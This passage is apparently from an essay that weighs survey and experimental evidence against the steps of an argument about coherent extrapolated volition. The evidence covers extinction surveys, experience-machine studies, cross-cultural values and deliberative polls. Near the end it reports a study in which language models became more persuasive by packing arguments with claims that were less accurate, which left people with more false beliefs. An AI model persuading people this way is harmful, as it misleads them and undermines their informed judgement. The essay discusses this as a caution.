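| People become sterile instead of dying | 47% | 29% |
| Reminder that survivors could have a long future | 50% | 39% |
| The long future is also wonderful | 77% | 67% |

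The last two rows matter most here. Describing humanity's long future as free of war, crime and sadness raised the share by about 27 points in both countries, compared with only reminding people that the future could be long. If people wanted humanity to continue whatever its life was like, the reminder should have been enough. Part of the rise may have come from a statement in the same version that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture, but those are also things people value besides bare survival.

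No group in these experiments read about a long and miserable future, which would have been the most direct test. The 50 percent who responded to the reminder alone probably imagined a tolerable future, so their answers don't show that half of people value survival for its own sake. In a separate sample of 183 Americans, people expected the future to be roughly as good as the present, and those who expected a better future tended to think extinction was worse (a correlation of 0.51).

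The zebra result gives the survival-only argument some support. People were more likely to find extinction uniquely bad when it happened to zebras, whose individual deaths presumably upset them less, than when it happened to humans. Some people seem to care that a species continues. People may have the same concern for humans but overlook it when they are thinking about billions of deaths.

Schubert and colleagues also found hints about reflection. People who did better on puzzles with a tempting wrong answer were more likely to find extinction uniquely bad. Among 71 people who had made reducing existential risk their main cause, 86 percent of those who gave the usual ranking found extinction uniquely bad even in the basic version. These people have thought about extinction more than most, but they may have taken up the cause because they already held this view.

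A more direct test of whether existence is enough comes from *Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2022), which surveyed 474 Americans. Participants read about a world of 1,000 people, some of whom always feel as if they are falling in love and some as if they are being tortured. In half the cases, everyone instead had the same mixture of both. Participants then said what percentage of happiness the world would need for its existence to be better than its non-existence. Someone who valued existence whatever it was like could have answered zero, but the average answer was about 75 percent.

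Torture may be more intense than love, so a later experiment with 278 people used mild feelings and specified that the good and bad feelings were equally strong. The average answer for a divided population fell to 62 percent. The most common answer was 51 percent, which suggests that many people weighed happiness and suffering equally.

These answers limit how much value people can have placed on existence as such. Suppose a happy life counts as +1 and an unhappy one as −1, a fraction h of people are happy, and the world gets a bonus e per person merely for existing. It breaks even when

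e + h − (1 − h) = 0, so h = (1 − e)/2.

Any bonus for existence should therefore lower the answer below 50 percent, and a bonus of 1 should lower it to zero. The average answer was above 50 percent. People may still have given existence some bonus if they also counted suffering more heavily than happiness, but the bonus can't have been large. The survival-only argument could still hold, because the world in the question was imaginary and people may feel an attachment to actual humanity that they don't feel to a thousand strangers.

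Caviola and colleagues also asked 157 people about adding one person to a world of a million people whose lives were exactly neutral. On a scale where 4 meant no change, adding another neutral person scored 4.23, an extremely happy one 5.06 and an extremely unhappy one 3.08. Participants therefore slightly preferred adding a neutral person, about a fifth as strongly as they preferred adding an extremely happy one. The answers are also evidence against the idea that most people hold the procreation asymmetry, on which adding a happy person makes the world neither better nor worse.

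Agreement about survival is wide but incomplete. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) surveyed two American samples, of 185 and 251 people, and a Chinese sample of 143. Between 66 and 70 percent said it would be bad if humanity died out within the next century, 21 to 27 percent said it would be neither good nor bad, and 7 to 9 percent said it would be good. Some of those who didn't say it would be bad might change their minds if they knew more, but if even one of them didn't, survival would fail gRR's test of unanimity.

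The larger American sample also ranked eight public priorities. Preventing extinction came sixth, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. Participants were ranking problems to work on, and most thought extinction unlikely, so the result doesn't mean they care more about healthcare than about humanity's existence. The first American sample put the chance of extinction this century at a median of 5 percent and said it would have to reach 30 percent to become the top priority. Coleman and colleagues gave other participants 10 to 15 minutes of training in multiplying probabilities by stakes. Their priorities stayed the same rather than shifting towards survival, though such short training allows very little reflection.

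### Whether people would settle for contentment

The step about self-editing depends on the assumption that people could give up what they value and be satisfied with whatever they got. The experiments that come closest to testing this use a thought experiment that the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1974. A machine can give you any experience you like, such as writing a great novel, while you float in a tank, unaware that the experience isn't real. Nozick expected people to refuse, and many philosophers took the refusal to show that people want more than pleasant experiences.

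Felipe De Brigard suspected that people refuse because they dislike leaving the life they have. In *If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?* (2010), he reversed the choice by asking American students to imagine they had been in a machine all along and to say whether they wanted to leave. He told one group of 24 that they would wake up in a maximum-security prison, and another that they would wake up as a multimillionaire artist in Monaco. He told a third group nothing about the life outside.

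In *Nozick's Experience Machine Is Dead, Long Live the Experience Machine!* (Weijers 2014), Dan Weijers tried to remove status quo bias by asking students in New Zealand to choose between an experience machine and reality for a stranger, Boris, who had spent half his life in each. Boris had enjoyed the machine far more, so the responses couldn't show whether students thought reality was worthless or only that it wasn't worth losing so much pleasure.

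In *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, Rowland (2017) separated these explanations by telling 81 people that Boris would be equally happy either way. In *Experience Machine Experiments*, Weijers (2018) went back to asking people about themselves, and told one group that all their family and friends had already entered machines of their own. Hindriks and Douven (2018) replaced the machine with a pill that gives pleasant feelings but leaves people in the real world.

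| Experiment | Participants | Share choosing the machine or pill |
|---|---|---|
| Nozick's version, tested by Weijers | 79 | 16% |
| De Brigard, prison outside | 24 | 87% |
| De Brigard, riches outside | 24 | 50% |
| De Brigard, nothing said about outside | 24 | 46% |
| Weijers, Boris happier in the machine | About 80 | 55% |
| Rowland, Boris equally happy | 81 | 10% |
| Weijers, choosing for oneself | 140 | 42% |
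| Weijers, family and friends in machines too | 101 | 68% |
| Hindriks and Douven, machine | Not compared here | 29% |
| Hindriks and Douven, pill | Not compared here | 53% |

Attachment to the status quo clearly affects the answers. Half of De Brigard's students chose to stay in a machine rather than leave it for a rich life in Monaco, which would be unlikely if everyone strongly preferred reality for its own sake. But his groups were very small, and his reversed question creates its own status quo bias towards staying in the machine. Leaving would also have meant losing everyone the students had known there.

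In Weijers's results, the share choosing the machine rose by about 40 percentage points between Nozick's version and the one about Boris. Clearing up distracting details accounted for about 16 of those points, choosing for a stranger for another 12, and giving Boris a life already divided between machine and reality for the last 12. Some people were distracted because they didn't accept the terms of the story. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, about a third of those who refused Nozick's offer gave reasons like this, such as a fear that the machine would break down.

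When the two lives were equally happy, 73 of Rowland's 81 participants chose reality for Boris. Seven of the other eight had ticked the wrong box or thought the machine would be safer or more pleasant. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the study as badly flawed because it offered no option for people who thought the two lives equally good. That criticism is fair, but participants also explained their choices, and Rowland reports that only one of the 73 said it made no difference. If many had been indifferent, their choices should also have split more evenly.

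The results suggest that many people want real things as well as pleasant experiences and will trade one for the other. This counts against the claim that people would be equally satisfied with any world. Even those who chose the machine cared a great deal about how life feels.

The effect of family and friends supports the same conclusion. The share of people willing to leave reality rose from 42 to 68 percent when all their family and friends had gone into machines. For about a quarter of people, the company of particular people seems to have been much of what made reality worth choosing.

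None of these experiments tests quite the same choice as self-editing. In Nozick's machine, Ann still wants a garden and falsely believes that she has one. If she edits her desires instead, she knows that she has a car park and loves it. The pill is closer because it changes how people feel about a world they still see correctly. Just over half accepted it, but someone who takes the pill can keep their garden. Nobody has asked people whether they would take it if it meant losing everything else they care about.

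Cleverer or better-trained people also seem unlikely to give steadier answers. Guido Löhr (2018) compared philosophers with laypeople on several versions of the experience machine. The philosophers were only slightly more consistent, and they disregarded the scenario's conditions about as often. Extrapolated people are supposed to think much better than philosophers do, so we can infer little from this about what they would conclude. But it does suggest that people's present answers to strange cases are poor evidence of their settled values.

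### How much people share across cultures

Studies across cultures give some idea of how much agreement CEV would have to start from. In *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019) searched anthropologists' accounts of 60 societies for moral judgments about seven kinds of behaviour that they expected people everywhere to approve of: helping family, helping one's group, returning favours, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed goods fairly and respecting property. Of the 962 judgments they found, 961 were favourable. The exception came from Chuuk, in Micronesia, where people could admire open theft as a show of dominance.

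This is strong evidence that some kinds of moral approval are very widespread, though it has gaps. *Universality and Cultural Diversity in Moral Reasoning and Judgment* objects that the theory behind the study neglects disgust and ideas of purity, where cultures might differ most. Studies that code old ethnographies are also limited by those sources. *Gods are watching and so what?*, which concerns beliefs about divine punishment, lists missing data and unrepresentative samples of societies among the common problems. For example, an anthropologist who wrote nothing about fairness may have found no concern for it, or may have been studying something else.

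A shared value can also give people opposite wishes, which cancel out in CEV. This would happen if Ann and Ben both think it good to be loyal to one's own group and their groups are at war. Wishes for fair division and returned favours can add up among strangers, but those based on loyalty and bravery often can't. The figure of 961 out of 962 therefore overstates how much the machine could act on, though it could still learn something from several of the seven values about how people should treat one another.

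In a 1992 study by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, 40 samples of students and teachers from 20 countries, with about 200 people in each sample, rated 56 values, such as freedom, wealth and honesty, on a scale from −1 to 7. As Curry and colleagues summarise the results, some types of value were nearly universal, including benevolence (care for the people around you) and universalism (concern for everyone and for nature). But tradition and conformity mattered more in communal societies, while choosing one's own path mattered more in societies built on contracts between individuals.

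Schwartz and Anat Bardi (2001) later compared how people ranked these types of value. Teachers in 56 nations and students in 54 gave similar rankings on average, as did broader samples from 13 nations. Benevolence, self-direction and universalism came near the top, and power near the bottom. In 83 percent of the samples, the ranking correlated at 0.80 or higher with the overall ranking.

In surveys that asked people to rate 56 values, people from very different places rated other people's welfare highly, so their values seem to include a good deal of concern for welfare even before extrapolation. The main criticism is that people were rating words. Giving "equality" a 6 requires no sacrifice, and two people who do so may want quite different laws. Averages also hide the minority in each country who put power first. None of the 56 values is the survival of humanity, so the surveys can't show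 whether people would rank it above the rest.

### What informed discussion changes

Deliberative polling, developed by the political scientist James Fishkin, comes closer to the conditions Yudkowsky described, since participants learn more and talk with people who disagree with them. Organisers survey a random sample of the public, give them balanced briefing papers, and bring them together for a few days to talk in small groups and question experts. Then they repeat the survey.

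Some of the changes are large. In a series of polls that Texas electricity companies held in the late 1990s, the share of customers willing to pay a little more for renewable energy rose from 52 to 84 percent. In 2019, Fishkin and colleagues brought more than 500 American voters together for a long weekend called America in One Room. The share of Republicans who wanted to require undocumented immigrants to go home before applying to live in the country legally fell from 79 to 40 percent. Among Democrats, support for giving children a government bond at birth fell from 62 to 21 percent.

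On these questions, people moved towards the other party. But the organisers had chosen topics on which the parties were far apart, which left plenty of room to move closer. Christian List, Robert Luskin, Fishkin and Iain McLean (2013) looked at a range of earlier polls and found that after discussion, people agreed more about how the options were related, but did not generally agree more about what to do. They were more likely to rank the options as if they lay along a single line, for example from least to most public spending, with each person preferring options nearer to their own favourite.

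This matters because a group whose rankings all fit one line can't have a cycle in which majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Such cycles are part of what makes Arrow's theorem worrying. So discussion may help people settle on a compromise even when they still want different things. An extrapolation with the same effect would give the machine more to act on.

The polls give no sign that reflection strips away people's values. A Republican who changes his mind about immigration after learning how the system works may care about fairness and order as much as he did before. But the polls mostly cover policies, and a weekend is too short to test what a thousand years of thought would do, so they can't rule out that people would eventually lose their final values.

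Language models now let researchers ask about values more directly. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024), Oliver Klingefjord, Ryan Lowe and Joe Edelman had a chatbot interview 500 Americans about three divisive questions, including one about advice on abortion. The chatbot asked people what they would pay attention to in making a good choice, and wrote up each answer as a value. Participants then read stories about someone who moved from one value to another and judged whether that person had become wiser. The researchers combined these judgments into a map of which values people see as improvements on others.

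This process is a small-scale version of what the clause about becoming the people we wish we were describes. Participants could often recognise a value as wiser than one they had started with, and 89 percent felt that the process represented them well. The values near the top of the map were about how to care for and advise someone. But each judgment covered only one short step, and Armstrong's chain of selves shows that a series of acceptable steps can still end badly.

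Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues (2024) trained a language model to write statements that a group can accept. In a study with 5,734 participants, it drafted and revised these statements from the opinions of small British groups. People preferred its drafts to those of human mediators 56 percent of the time, and groups tended to be less divided afterwards. A statement that everyone can accept may be vaguer than what any of them believes, so this kind of agreement can make people's views seem more alike than they are.

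Two studies from 2025 give further reasons for caution. Lily Hong Zhang, Smitha Milli and colleagues questioned 15,000 people in five countries and found that their preferences varied much more than the answers of 21 leading language models. If a model writes all the options, people may agree partly because it has left out the ones they would have disagreed about. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues tested how well 19 models could change people's minds on 707 political issues, with nearly 77,000 participants. Models were most persuasive when they packed their arguments with information, but the methods that made them more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. A person can therefore leave a conversation full of apparent facts with new opinions and more false beliefs. Extrapolation by argument would have to avoid this, and we couldn't tell whether it had succeeded just by seeing that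 people had changed their minds.

### Which step each result affects

| Step of the argument | Evidence that bears on it | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Only shared wishes count | Curry and colleagues; Schwartz; Coleman and colleagues | People widely share some values about how to treat others, while a minority doesn't share the wish for survival |
| Reflection removes wishes | Deliberative polls; interviews by language model | Opinions about policy change a good deal, with no sign that people end up valuing less |
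| People need not keep any desire | Experience-machine experiments | Many would trade reality for pleasure, but few are indifferent to reality when pleasure is equal |
| Only survival remains | Schubert and colleagues; Caviola and colleagues | The value people put on survival depends heavily on how good life would be |
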